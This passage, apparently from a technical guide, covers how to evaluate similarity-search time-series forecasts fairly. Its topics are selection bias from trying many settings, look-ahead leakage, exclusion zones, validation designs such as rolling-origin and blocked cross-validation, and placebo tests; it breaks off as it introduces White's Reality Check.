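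Suppose an analyst tries ten window sizes, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the test statistics have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. A useless model then passes at least one test about 12% of the time. To bring this back to 5%, the analyst would have to raise the threshold for the largest statistic from 1.64 to about 2.1.

Rossi and Inoue evaluate the model over a wide range of window sizes and base the test on all of them. This avoids the errors of relying on one size and of picking the best size afterwards. They apply the method to exchange-rate models. The Reality Check, a test for the best of many forecasting rules, follows a similar logic.

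Analysts also choose the date that divides the record into a part for estimation and a part for evaluation. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, study what happens when analysts try several dates. If one test evaluates the last half of the record and another the last quarter, and the differences in accuracy between the two models being compared are independent over time, the test statistics have a correlation of only √(0.25/0.5), or 0.71. Trying both tests raises the rate of false positives from 5% to about 8%.

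The problem gets worse with more freedom to choose the split date. In a 2011 draft of the paper, Hansen and Timmermann found that searching over split dates could more than triple the rejection rate of conventional tests, so a nominal 5% test could wrongly favour a model more than 15% of the time. False positives are most likely when the evaluation period is short, whereas the tests are best at detecting real predictive ability when it is long. An analyst should therefore be especially careful if a similarity search works only over the last few years.

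Hansen and Timmermann propose a test that accounts for all the split dates an analyst might have considered. In forecasts of stock returns and inflation, they found that the conclusion could depend critically on when the evaluation period began.

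## How does information from the future enter the search?

Look-ahead leakage can occur in a backtest because the later values are in the same file as the rest of the record, and nothing stops the program from reading them. This problem is separate from choosing among many settings, which inflates backtest results even if every search looks only at the past.

### Which candidates may a forecaster use?

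Suppose a forecaster at time t wants the next h values. A candidate window that ends at time s has a continuation that runs from s + 1 to s + h. The candidate is admissible only if that whole continuation is already in the past:

$$s+h\le t.$$

Take a forecast made on the evening of 31 March 2025 for the first seven days of April. A candidate that ends on 24 March is admissible, because its continuation ends on 31 March. A candidate that ends on 28 March has a continuation that runs until 4 April, so four of its seven values are still unknown. In general, a candidate that ends j steps before the forecast date brings in h − j future values if j is less than h. (A forecaster could still use its first j values for the first j steps of the forecast.)

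The rule excludes more of the recent past at longer horizons. A forecast of the next twelve months can use only candidates that ended at least a year ago, no matter how closely later ones match. The rule also applies to forecasters who train a model on their matches, since every outcome in the training data must have happened by time t.

### When a continuation runs past the forecast date

Cakiroglu and colleagues show how easily this error occurs, even in their rule that repeats the last complete cycle. The simpler formula for that rule forecasts each value with the one p steps before it:

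$$\hat y_{t+i}=y_{t+i-p}.$$

Beyond the first cycle, the faulty version copies values from the test period. With a 24-hour cycle and a horizon of 336 hours, 312 of the 336 forecasts (93%) are actual values recorded one day before the target but after the forecast was made. On the hourly data from transformer 2, this version's error was 15% lower than that of the neural networks, while the correct version's error was 6% higher.

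The researchers noticed the mistake when they let the program choose p using validation data. The program chose p = 2 for every smooth series. Under the faulty formula, this means copying the true value from two steps before the target.

How much the leak lowers the measured error depends on the series. In a random walk whose steps have variance σ², the faulty copy is always 24 steps from its target, so its mean squared error is 24σ² at every horizon. The correct copy falls further behind with each cycle, and its error averages 180σ² over the 336 steps. The leak therefore removes 87% of the error, although the steps are unpredictable. With a lag of p steps, the faulty error is pσ², which is why tuning favours the shortest lag. The leak makes no difference if the series repeats a fixed cycle with independent noise, because both versions then have an error of twice the noise variance.

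### Leaks that the dates don't reveal

A search can satisfy the rule for every candidate and still use information from the future, for example through scaling. With a single variable, dividing the whole record by a constant changes every distance by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With several variables, scaling can change the ranking because it affects how much each variable contributes to the distance.

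Suppose an analyst backtests an electricity price forecast for 1 March 2021 by matching days on temperature and gas price, each divided by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the gas price is 5 euros in the data up to that date, but 40 euros in the full record to 2023. Using the full-record figure makes a difference in gas prices count one-eighth as much, so the search picks days that a forecaster in 2021 would not have picked. These matches may be better or worse, but the backtest is measuring a forecast that no one could have made at the time.

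Normalising each window by its own mean and standard deviation avoids the problem, as does estimating the scale on earlier data only. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, forecasting the S&P 500 share index for 2020 with a scale based on 2015 to 2019.

Clustering methods that label each day by type can leak future information in the same way if they define the types from the full record. For example, a heatwave in July 2022 may create a type for extreme heat. A backtest for June 2019 will then single out earlier hot days that a forecaster at the time would have grouped with ordinary summer days.

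In economics, information from the future often enters the search through revised data. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It later revised the figure to more than 8%. In early 2009, a forecaster looking for similar quarters would have matched that quarter to moderate recessions, while a backtest using today's figures would match it to severe ones. The archive should hold the figures as they stood on each forecast date.

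Labels for economic regimes often arrive late too. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. If a backtest for March 2008 searches only past recessions because that month is now classified as part of a recession, it uses a label that did not exist until nine months later.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of variables. An analyst who knows that gas prices drove electricity prices in 2022 may add gas prices to the distance measure and then run the backtest on 2022. Checking dates can't reveal this, because every gas price was public at the time and only the reason for including it came later. The backtest therefore needs a fixed procedure that chooses the variables from the data available at each date.

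Variables that cover the forecast period can also leak future information. A forecaster knows next week's holidays but not next week's weather, so a backtest must use the weather forecast issued at the time. The benchmark *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) separates these two kinds of variable. Of its 100 forecasting tasks, 30 include time-varying variables whose values are known in advance, and 24 include variables known only up to the forecast date.

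### Related series that cover the test period

If the archive holds many series, "past" must mean earlier on the calendar. Suppose an analyst forecasts the S&P 500 on 21 February 2020, just before the pandemic crash, and the archive holds the German DAX index for all of 2020. The DAX window ending that day is probably a close match, and its continuation contains the crash. This match breaks the rule because s equals t, but a program that checks for overlap only within the same series will accept it.

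Meyer and colleagues call this indirect leakage. They describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast ridership on the Madrid metro in 2024 with a model trained only on other transport series, such as bus and train ridership. When the training data stopped at the start of the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When the training data continued to the end of the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower.

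If the surprises in two series are roughly normal and have correlation ρ, seeing one series multiplies the typical error for the other by √(1 − ρ²). A 43% reduction therefore requires a correlation of about 0.82, which is plausible for transport in one city.

Almost every training series in Madrid resembled the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a leak confined to a few of the training series. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, of which only seven were share indices, and withheld the S&P 500. In one version the indices stopped in December 2019. In the other they ran to December 2020, which leaked about 1,600 of 205,000 observations.

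Up to 1 May 2020, the mean absolute error averaged 190 with the leak and 217 without it, or 12% lower with the leak. The leaking version did better in eight of ten training runs. For the rest of the year, the two versions had almost the same average error. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, whose companies are also in the S&P 500, so the leak was small but very informative. All ten runs cover the same crash, so they are weak evidence about other periods.

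Meyer and colleagues propose one cutoff for all series. The test data must begin after the latest training observation of any model in the comparison. They also count a dataset as leaked if a model saw it only at a different frequency, because the versions remain highly correlated once they are aligned in time. Shchur and colleagues do not count such a dataset as leaked. For a similarity search, it is safer to count it, since a daily total for 5 April reveals a lot about the hourly values for that day.

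Clean data for comparing foundation models is hard to find. Meyer and colleagues traced the 401 datasets behind 22 of these models and found that only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of them. Shchur and colleagues therefore rely on developers to report any overlap. This includes overlap with the training portion of each dataset, because a foundation model is supposed to forecast series it has never seen. A similarity search may use that portion freely because it comes before the test period.

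### Cutting windows before splitting the data

To train a forecasting model, analysts cut the record into overlapping examples, each with an input window and an outcome to predict. If they divide the examples into training and test sets after cutting, examples on either side of the boundary share values.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on 1,462 daily temperatures with an LSTM, a type of neural network. They compared cutting the series into windows before splitting it into training and test data with cutting it after the split. The table shows how much lower the root mean squared error was when they cut first, with ten-day inputs. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves out one of ten blocks at a time.

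| Days ahead | Training and test sets | Training, validation and test sets | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

By the admissibility rule, a single split leaks little information from the future, because all the training outcomes come before the first test outcome. There is no leak for forecasts one day ahead. At longer horizons, only the first few test forecasts can benefit from an outcome that was still unknown when they were made. In ten-fold cross-validation, most test blocks have training data on both sides, and the training examples just after a block use its outcomes as inputs. A gap between the blocks, called purging or an embargo, prevents this.

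Overlap alone probably doesn't explain the figures near 20%. Each block contains about 145 examples. For forecasts three days ahead, about 12 examples at each end share values with a training example, which together make up 17% of the block. Even if the leak removed all the error in these examples, the root mean squared error would fall by only about 9%, assuming that all examples are equally hard to forecast. The rest may come from another difference between the two procedures, such as the examples lost at each boundary when the analyst splits first.

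The results are also erratic. With leakage, the ten-fold error was 1.86 for forecasts one day ahead but 1.68 for two days ahead, which should be harder. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that short input windows make leakage worse, but at one day ahead the ten-fold figure is highest for the 7-day window, at 7.2%, compared with 4.8% for 3 days and 3.7% for 10 days. The study covers one dataset and one type of model. Splitting first doesn't make ten-fold cross-validation a fair backtest either, because the model still trains on blocks that come after the one it forecasts.

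### Matches that are almost the query itself

Overlapping windows cause a separate problem when a model has to learn how to use its matches. During training, the query window is itself part of the archive. Unless it is excluded, the closest match is the query window itself, at distance zero, followed by the same window shifted by one step. The continuation is then almost exactly the outcome the model has to predict, so the model can learn to copy it and use nothing else. Its forecasts are then worse on new data, where no such match exists.

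Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics*, where their method adds details from past continuations to another model's forecast. They build the archive only from training data, which keeps out the test period but does not remove the shortcut during training. They therefore also impose an exclusion zone, so that for a query window of L values starting at t, the search ignores every candidate that starts between t − L and t + L.

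This zone keeps the input windows apart, but the continuations can still overlap if the horizon H is longer than L. With 96 input values and a horizon of 720, the zone allows a candidate that starts 97 steps before the query window, although its continuation shares 623 of its 720 values with the query's. The shared values appear 97 steps later in the candidate's continuation than in the query's, so copying them directly helps less, but a flexible network might learn to shift them back. To prevent any overlap between the two examples, the zone must exclude all starting points less than L + H steps away.

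Exclusion zones are much older than retrieval models. Researchers call them Theiler windows, after James Theiler, who wrote about them in 1986. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) uses one when estimating a system's dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The moments just before and after the query lie on a one-dimensional curve through it, so counting them can make the estimate too low. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) applies the same restriction to forecasting from analogues.

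The exclusion zone around the query window should be wide enough that the remaining candidates don't resemble the window merely because they are close in time. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) excludes one hour (four readings) on either side because the atmosphere changes smoothly from one reading to the next. *Is Seismic Forecasting Possible with Physics-based AI?* (2026) uses roughly the window's own length.

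That can be too narrow in a persistent series. In a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.98, windows must be about 150 steps apart before their expected squared distance reaches 95% of that between unrelated windows. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* describes a plot that helps with choosing the width by showing how the distance between points depends on the time between them. The zone should extend to where the distances level off. *Using Curvature to Select the Time Lag for Delay Reconstruction* (2020) starts with a narrow zone and adjusts it until the results settle, which in one case gives a zone of 271 data points.

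An exclusion zone does not replace the admissibility rule. For a forecast one step ahead, the rule permits a candidate that ended one step ago and shares nearly all its values with the query window. A backtest can legitimately use this candidate, and doing so may well help in a persistent series, but any gain is probably due to recency. At long horizons, the rule already excludes the most recent windows.

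### Why do the measured effects differ so much?

The Madrid leak cut the error by 43%, but Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found no advantage from contamination in Chronos. Its training data include daily records from one group of American rain gauges. The study compared its forecasts for 299 windows from those gauges with its forecasts for 300 windows from nearby gauges outside the training data, all from 2010 to 2014. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five models from other families whose published training data include neither group also did slightly worse on those gauges, which suggests that those gauges are harder to forecast.

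Yang and colleagues calculated that a hidden advantage could be at most 4.2% to 4.6% of the model's loss, depending on the model's size, given the statistical uncertainty. Adjusting for difficulty raised this limit to between 4.8% and 5.2%, and stricter checks raised it to as much as 5.8%. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the values that occurred, and a 5% advantage would mean giving them about 10% more probability. These percentages are not comparable with the reductions in forecast error in the other experiments. Most days were dry, so the model's median forecast was usually zero, and ordinary error measures hardly differed even between large and small versions of Chronos.

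The study also does not rule out a real effect. It would reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the upper limit is lower than that because the measured difference happened to be in the opposite direction. Half the comparison gauges were within 39 km of a gauge in the training data and recorded many of the same storms. If Chronos benefited from related series, it may have done so in both groups, which the comparison would not show. The result is therefore compatible with the Madrid experiment.

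A second experiment helps explain why the effect was so small. Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall windows to the training data of six models and counted how often a model had to see a window before it forecast that window measurably better. The models needed 8 to 80 exposures, except for the small version of Moirai, another foundation model, which showed no effect even after 320. One version of Chronos needed 20, but in Chronos's original training each day of a gauge's record came up only about once, and an exact window almost never came up. TimesFM, a model from Google, also responded to near-copies of a window and to mixtures of it with other series after 20 to 40 exposures, so related series may matter more for TimesFM.

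Contamination may matter more for larger models. Meyer and colleagues summarise a comparison of two versions of Moirai, one trained on a small part of the evaluation data. The contaminated version's percentage error was on average 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. The gap was 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one. Yang and colleagues note that this compares two entire training sets, so the leak may not account for all of the gap.

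The effect of a leak depends largely on how directly the leaked values reach the forecast. The faulty periodic copy puts them directly into the forecast. In Madrid, the model learned from many series that moved with the target during the test period. In pretraining, a leaked window is perhaps one in ten million, and later training can overwrite whatever the network learned from it. The effect also depends on how predictable the series is without the leak and how many test forecasts the leak reaches.

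A similarity search is much closer to the faulty copy than to pretraining. A network may have to train on a window dozens of times before it memorizes it, but a search looks for the closest match, so it can retrieve a leaked near-duplicate that appears only once among a million legitimate candidates. The small effects in pretraining therefore don't justify being less strict about what goes into an archive.

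## Which validation designs measure the error of the whole search?

A backtest measures the error of a whole similarity search only if it repeats every step at each test date, including scaling the variables and choosing the settings, using the data available then. If the analyst chooses the window length beforehand on the full record, for example, the score leaves out the errors that a bad choice would have caused.

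The designs below all use the same example, a monthly series from January 2015 to December 2024. The search compares the latest 12 months with earlier 12-month windows and forecasts the next three months from what followed the closest matches.

### A single holdout

The simplest design sets aside the end of the record as a holdout. The analyst chooses the settings on data up to December 2022, freezes the archive at that date, and forecasts 2023 and 2024. The archive has 82 admissible candidates, the last of which ends in September 2022. There are 22 forecasts, the first covering January to March 2023 and the last covering October to December 2024.

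This exposes settings that worked only by luck before 2023, but it gives little evidence about how the search performs in conditions that did not occur in 2023 or 2024. *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction* (Doll, Liesch and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for groundwater, where an exceptionally dry period may fall entirely within the test years. The design also withholds a fifth of the record, so it tests the search on a smaller archive than the 106 candidates a forecaster could use in January 2025.

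### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout gives a fair score the first time it is used. If the analyst then changes the rule because of that score and tests the new version on the same holdout, the holdout has become part of the tuning data, even if no program trains on it, because the analyst carries information from one version to the next.

Repeated use can do more damage than picking the best of several rules. Suppose an analyst has 25 useless rules that guess by coin toss whether the series will rise or fall in each of the 24 holdout months. The best of them will be right in about 70% of the months. But the analyst can also reverse every rule that was right less than half the time, and then take a majority vote. With m rules and n months, the vote's expected accuracy on the holdout is about

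$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below the value in brackets. Here that is 79%, while the accuracy on new data is still 50%. Each reversal uses a little information about the 24 outcomes, and the vote adds it all up.

Few analysts would do this on purpose, but one who sees that the rule failed in March 2023, adds a variable that fixes it, and then looks for the next failure is doing something similar. Doll and colleagues recommend a final test on data not used for training or model selection. The data can serve this purpose only once, so it helps to log every time anyone looks at the test results.

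### Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation moves the forecast date forward and repeats the search each time. In the example, the first forecast date is the end of December 2019, when there are 46 admissible candidates. The number grows by one each month and reaches 103 at the last forecast date, in September 2024. This gives 58 forecasts covering five years.

The errors show whether the search worked throughout or only in one period. The design also prevents look-ahead leakage, provided the program ignores later data. To check this, the analyst can delete all data after a forecast date and run the program again. If the forecast changes, the program was using later data.

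Rolling-origin evaluation does not correct for the choice of settings. If the analyst runs it for 1,800 combinations and reports the best score, that score has the selection bias described earlier. As with any holdout, repeated use also makes the results less reliable. The design never scores forecasts for the first five years. The earliest forecasts it does score rely on a small archive, so the average error may be higher than the search's current error.

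### How many test cases are there really?

The 58 forecasts are not 58 independent tests, because the periods they cover overlap. The forecasts made in January and February have two months in common, so a shock in March affects both.

A random walk shows how much this matters. If the forecast is no change, the error h months ahead is the sum of h independent steps. Two forecasts made j months apart share h − j of those steps, so their errors have correlation 1 − j/h. For normal errors, the squared errors have the square of that correlation. Adding up these correlations gives an effective sample size of about

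$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(1-j/h)^2}=\frac{3h}{2h^2+1}\,n.$$

The table applies this to monthly forecasts of outcomes between January 2020 and December 2024. The last column is the standard error of the measured mean squared error, as a share of the true mean squared error.

| Months ahead | Forecasts | Equivalent independent forecasts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 18% |
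| 3 | 58 | 27 | 27% |
| 6 | 55 | 14 | 38% |
| 12 | 49 | 6 | 57% |

For long horizons, the effective number of independent forecasts is about 1.5n/h. Forecasting every month therefore gives only about 50% more information than waiting for each forecast period to end before making the next forecast. The 22 three-month-ahead forecasts in the two-year holdout are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If volatility clusters, these effective numbers are even lower.

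### Nested validation

Nested validation adds an inner test for choosing the settings. In the example, the analyst chooses new settings every December and uses them for the following year's forecasts.

1. At the end of December 2019, take the forecasts that each combination of settings would have made between December 2017 and September 2019. There are 22 per combination, and all their outcomes are known by then.
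2. Pick the combination with the lowest error.
3. Use it for the forecasts from December 2019 to November 2020, repeating the search every month.
4. In December 2020, choose again using the outcomes known by then, and continue in the same way until the forecast made in September 2024.
5. Average the errors from steps 3 and 4 only.

The winning combination of settings may change from year to year, so the final score measures how well the procedure for choosing settings performs. The forecaster will use that same procedure in 2025.

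Nested validation of a similarity search takes little extra computation, because a forecast made in June 2019 with given settings is the same whether the analyst uses it to choose settings in 2019 or in 2023. The program can compute each forecast once and store the errors in a table with a row for each date and a column for each combination of settings. Choosing the settings then requires only a running average of each column.

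This design leaves little data for the first choice, which rests on 22 overlapping forecasts, equivalent to about ten independent ones, so that choice will often be poor. The outer score includes the damage from such choices, as it should, but not the effect of decisions made outside the loop, such as a list of possible variables drawn up with hindsight.

### Blocked cross-validation with purging and an embargo

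Rolling-origin evaluation tests only the later years. Blocked cross-validation tests every part of the record by dividing it into consecutive blocks and leaving out one at a time. With five two-year blocks, one test covers 2019 and 2020, using candidate periods from the years before and after.

Candidates near the boundaries of the test block can contain information about the test outcomes, so the analyst has to remove them. Purging drops every candidate whose continuation overlaps the block, which in this case means those that end between October 2018 and November 2020. A 12-month embargo also drops the windows that end between December 2020 and November 2021, because they can still include test months. A window that ends in June 2021, for example, contains the last six months of 2020. Of the 106 candidates in the full record, 68 remain, half from before the test block and half from after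 the embargo.

The gap does little harm in a long series. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, left out five observations on each side of blocks of about 800, and the results hardly differed from those without a gap. In the monthly example, purging and the embargo remove 16 candidates on top of the 22 windows from which the test forecasts start.

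Even with these gaps, a forecast for 2019 can copy what happened in 2022. The design therefore measures how well the search would work if the rules behind the series never changed, and it can miss a loss of accuracy over time. It is more useful for comparing settings when the record is short than for estimating next year's error. An analyst who uses it to choose settings still needs an outer test.

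### When is ordinary cross-validation acceptable?

Ordinary K-fold cross-validation shuffles the examples before dividing them into K groups, so a test month may have training months on either side. Researchers disagree about when this is acceptable for time series.

In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) defend cross-validation for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, as long as the errors are uncorrelated. They tested it on three kinds of simulated series, with 1,000 series of each kind and 200 values in each series. When the model was correctly specified, cross-validation estimated the true error more accurately than a single holdout. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar* provides an R function that runs this kind of cross-validation and includes a Ljung-Box test,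 which checks whether errors at different dates are correlated.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Suppose a left-out value is μ + ε, where μ is its expected value given the past and ε is noise with variance σ². If the model predicts μ̃, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2+E\big[(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2\big]-2E[\tilde\mu\,\varepsilon].$$

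Cross-validation should measure the first two terms. The last term is zero for independent data. In an autoregression, though, the noise in the left-out month carries over into later months, which are still in the training data. The noise therefore affects the estimated coefficients and, through them, μ̃. The resulting bias can differ between models, so it can change which one is selected. Lusompa shows that the bias exists in general and fades as the sample grows, but does not measure its size. The bias was tiny in Schnaubelt's simulations of long, unchanging autoregressions, where ordinary cross-validation of a linear model was off by an average of 0.04 percentage points of the series' variance.

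The bias can be much larger for a similarity search. For example, a search might forecast a random walk, whose steps have variance σ², by averaging the continuations of the two closest windows. Ordinary cross-validation leaves out one month at a time, so the closest windows are usually the query window shifted one month back and one month forward. Their continuations are the values just before and just after the target, and the average of the two has a mean squared error of 0.5σ², although no forecast from past values alone can do better than σ². In actual use, the closest windows are usually those shifted one and two months back, and the error is 1.25σ². The cross-validated error is therefore 60% below the true one.

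This example does not meet the conditions set by Bergmeir and colleagues, because consecutive cross-validation errors have a correlation of −0.5. A Ljung-Box test would probably detect this correlation. Much the same happens in a persistent series that is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelation stay constant over time.

### What happens when the series changes?

The other dispute is about how often real series are stable enough for cross-validation. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič tested this, as did Schnaubelt. They hid the last part of each series, estimated the forecast error from the rest using several designs, and compared the estimates with the actual error on the hidden part.

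Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 validation designs on 62 real series, mostly hourly or daily, using one-step forecasts. They point out that earlier studies unfairly compared the average of several cross-validation errors with the error from a single holdout, so they added a repeated holdout. It picks ten random dates, trains on the 60% of the record before each date and tests on the next 10%. This design had the best average rank across all 62 series. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while designs that kept the data in time order tended to overestimate it.

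On the 31 stationary series, however, ordinary cross-validation ranked best, and on the other 31 it was among the worst. In a larger collection of 174 series, blocked cross-validation instead ranked best on the stationary series, and ordinary cross-validation was among the worst. The repeated holdout again did best on the non-stationary series. So the evidence for keeping time order in changing series is more consistent than the evidence for shuffling in stable ones.

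Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues ran an earlier experiment on 53 real series in *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They tuned the models separately inside each design, as nested validation requires. The designs that kept time order again ranked better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Schnaubelt simulated 1,000 series of 10,000 values for each type of change, to control how each series changed. The table shows the typical gap between the estimated and actual error of a linear model, in percentage points of the series' variance. The rolling-origin column gives results for the version that trains on all earlier data and tests on the next block.

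| Type of series | Last 10% as holdout | Ordinary cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Rolling origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Mean jumps | 10.4 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Coefficients weaken steadily by 10% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Coefficients jump | 8.5 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Cross-validation loses little when changes are cyclical, because the later data resemble the earlier data. It does badly when the series moves away from its past for good. Schnaubelt explains the trade-off with an approximation for a first-order autoregression. If the coefficient was φ₁ in the training period and is φ₂ in the test period, a model trained on n observations explains a share of the variance of roughly

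$$R^2\approx\varphi_2^2-(\varphi_2-\varphi_1)^2-\frac{1-\varphi_1^2}{n}.$$

This leaves out a small term for changes within the training period. The second term is the loss from the change in the coefficient, and the third is the loss from limited data. If the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the two losses are equal at 64 observations. With fewer observations, the loss from limited data is larger, which favours designs that train on most of the record.

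Schnaubelt's simulations show the same pattern. When the coefficients weakened by 10%, cross-validation, especially the blocked kind, gave the best error estimates for series shorter than about 2,000 values, and designs that kept time order gave the best estimates for longer ones. A monthly series of 120 values is far shorter than that, so blocked cross-validation may estimate its forecast error more precisely than rolling-origin evaluation, provided the change is slow. But Schnaubelt tested models that estimate a few coefficients or learn general patterns. A similarity search can copy a single later episode, so access to later data can lower its measured error more.

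Schnaubelt also tested the designs on S&P 500 stocks, using models that predicted which stocks would beat the median. For one of them, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), ordinary cross-validation understated the error rate by an average of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for blocked cross-validation and 0.27 for rolling origin. Accuracy in such tasks is typically about 54%, so a bias of 0.89 points is more than a fifth of the advantage over guessing.

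In contrast, Doll and colleagues found that blocked cross-validation gave the most representative estimates for 100 groundwater series, ahead of a repeated holdout, and that a single holdout gave the most uncertain ones. Their neural networks used only weather data, not past groundwater levels, so the result may not apply to a search that matches a series with its own past.

### A forward test

In a forward test, the analyst fixes the rule before the test data exist. For example, the analyst would store and date-stamp the program, settings, data sources and error measure on 31 December 2024. If the procedure chooses new settings every December, the stored program must do so too. The analyst would then record the first forecast, for January to March 2025, before any of those values are known.

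If the outcomes do not yet exist when the forecasts are made, look-ahead leakage of any kind is impossible, including leakage through revised data or hindsight in the choice of variables. Earlier tuning also cannot bias the score.

A forward test is slow. After two years, it has 22 overlapping forecasts, the same number as the holdout, and they cover only the conditions of those two years. If the analyst improves the rule halfway through, the new version needs a new test. Selection bias can also return if an analyst starts forward tests of 20 rules and reports only the one that did best, so the record should list every rule when the tests begin.

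## How can a good result be tested against chance?

Even in a fair backtest, a useless search can beat the baselines by luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if a stated null hypothesis, such as "similarity makes no difference", were true. A placebo search can estimate it by repeating the search on windows or data that contain no real relation. An analyst who tried many rules can also use tests that account for the scores of all of them.

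### Placebo searches

The simplest placebo replaces each match with a random admissible window. It should use as many windows as the real search, of about the same age, because averaging and recency can lower the error even if similarity does not. For example, the program could replace a match that ended 26 months ago with a random window that ended 20 to 32 months ago. If the real matches are only a few steps old, the random windows nearly coincide with them, and the test can hardly detect a difference.

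A single forecast proves very little, even if it is perfect. In the small example with six candidate windows, A and B gave a forecast of 7. Suppose the next value was 7. There are 15 ways to pick two windows out of six, and no other pair gives exactly 7, so the p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

With many forecast dates, each placebo run replaces the matches at every date and produces one average error. Suppose the analyst does 999 runs, and 12 of them have an error as low as the real search's. Then

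$$p=\frac{12+1}{999+1}=0.013.$$

The real search counts as one of the 1,000 because, under the null hypothesis, it is another random draw and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 runs, the p-value has a standard error of about 0.004.

Other placebos break different relations, so they test different null hypotheses.

| Placebo | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
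| Random windows of the same number and age | Averaging and recency | Among windows of the same age, similarity makes no difference |
| Shuffled continuations | All distances and matches | A window has no relation to its continuation |
| Phase randomisation | Autocorrelation and the length of any cycle | The series is linear, with normal noise and fixed rules |
| Block bootstrap | Patterns shorter than a block | Nothing older than about one block helps the forecast |

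Shuffling randomly reassigns continuations among the candidates that are admissible at the forecast date. In a persistent series this placebo is too easy to beat, because shuffling breaks the link between the level where a window ends and the level where its continuation starts. Measuring each continuation as changes from its window's last value reduces the problem. Neighbouring continuations also share most of their values, so the analyst should shuffle them in blocks.

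Phase randomisation creates a whole new series, called a surrogate. It treats the n values of the record as a sum of waves,

$$x_t=\bar x+\sum_k A_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{n}+\theta_k\right),$$

replaces every θₖ with a random angle, and adds the waves up again. The autocorrelations depend only on the Aₖ, so they stay the same, apart from small effects at the ends of the record. A daily cycle remains a daily cycle, though its shape changes. If a search does as well on the surrogates as on the real series, it has probably found nothing that a linear regression on past values could not use. A significant result is harder to interpret, because the surrogates also lack the calm and turbulent periods of many real series.

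A block bootstrap builds the new series from randomly chosen blocks of the old one. If a search uses 12-month windows and a three-month horizon, a six-month block cannot contain both a window and its continuation. Five-year blocks would leave most of these pairs intact, so the placebo would do nearly as well as the real search even if similarity mattered. For a persistent series, it is better to resample the changes and add them up, which avoids artificial jumps between blocks.

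Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) tested trading rules against chance in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* by multiplying the returns of all their rules on each date by the same random sign. This preserved the size of the returns and the correlation between rules, but made the direction of the returns unpredictable. Nagel used similar logic in two falsification tests of the stock-market strategy.

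A placebo must repeat everything the analyst did, including the choice of settings. If the analyst tried 20 independent useless settings and kept the best, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.987²⁰) that that setting's own p-value would be 0.013 or lower.

Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, give an example of how a test can mislead when the chosen setting is held fixed. They simulated a random walk of 800 days and tried many versions of a rule that trades on a fixed day of each month. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.62 over the first 400 days and about −1.02 over the rest. They then ran that version on 2,000 simulated series, and none gave a ratio as high as 1.62. Treated as a placebo test, this gives a p-value of 1/2,001 for a rule that cannot work on a random walk. The p-value is so low partly because the 2,000 series were white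 noise instead of random walks, and partly because the comparison leaves out the search that produced the 1.62.

Sun and Lyuu propose using simulated series for the opposite purpose. They train a neural network to generate series that resemble the historical one, and judge a rule by how it performs across them. These series should preserve any real relation, so a good rule should perform well on them. In experiments where they knew the true process, the network's series led to the same verdict as the true process for 73% to 100% of the versions of a rule. With real data, the network learns from only one history and may reproduce its chance patterns.

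### The best of many rules

Repeating a large search hundreds of times can take too much computation. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, offers a test that needs only the forecast errors of every rule the analyst tried. Let fₖ,ₜ be the benchmark's loss at date t minus the loss of rule k, and f̄ₖ its average over n dates. The null hypothesis is that even the best rule has no true advantage over the benchmark. The test statistic is

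$$V=\max_k \sqrt n\,\bar f_k.$$

The bootstrap then works as follows.

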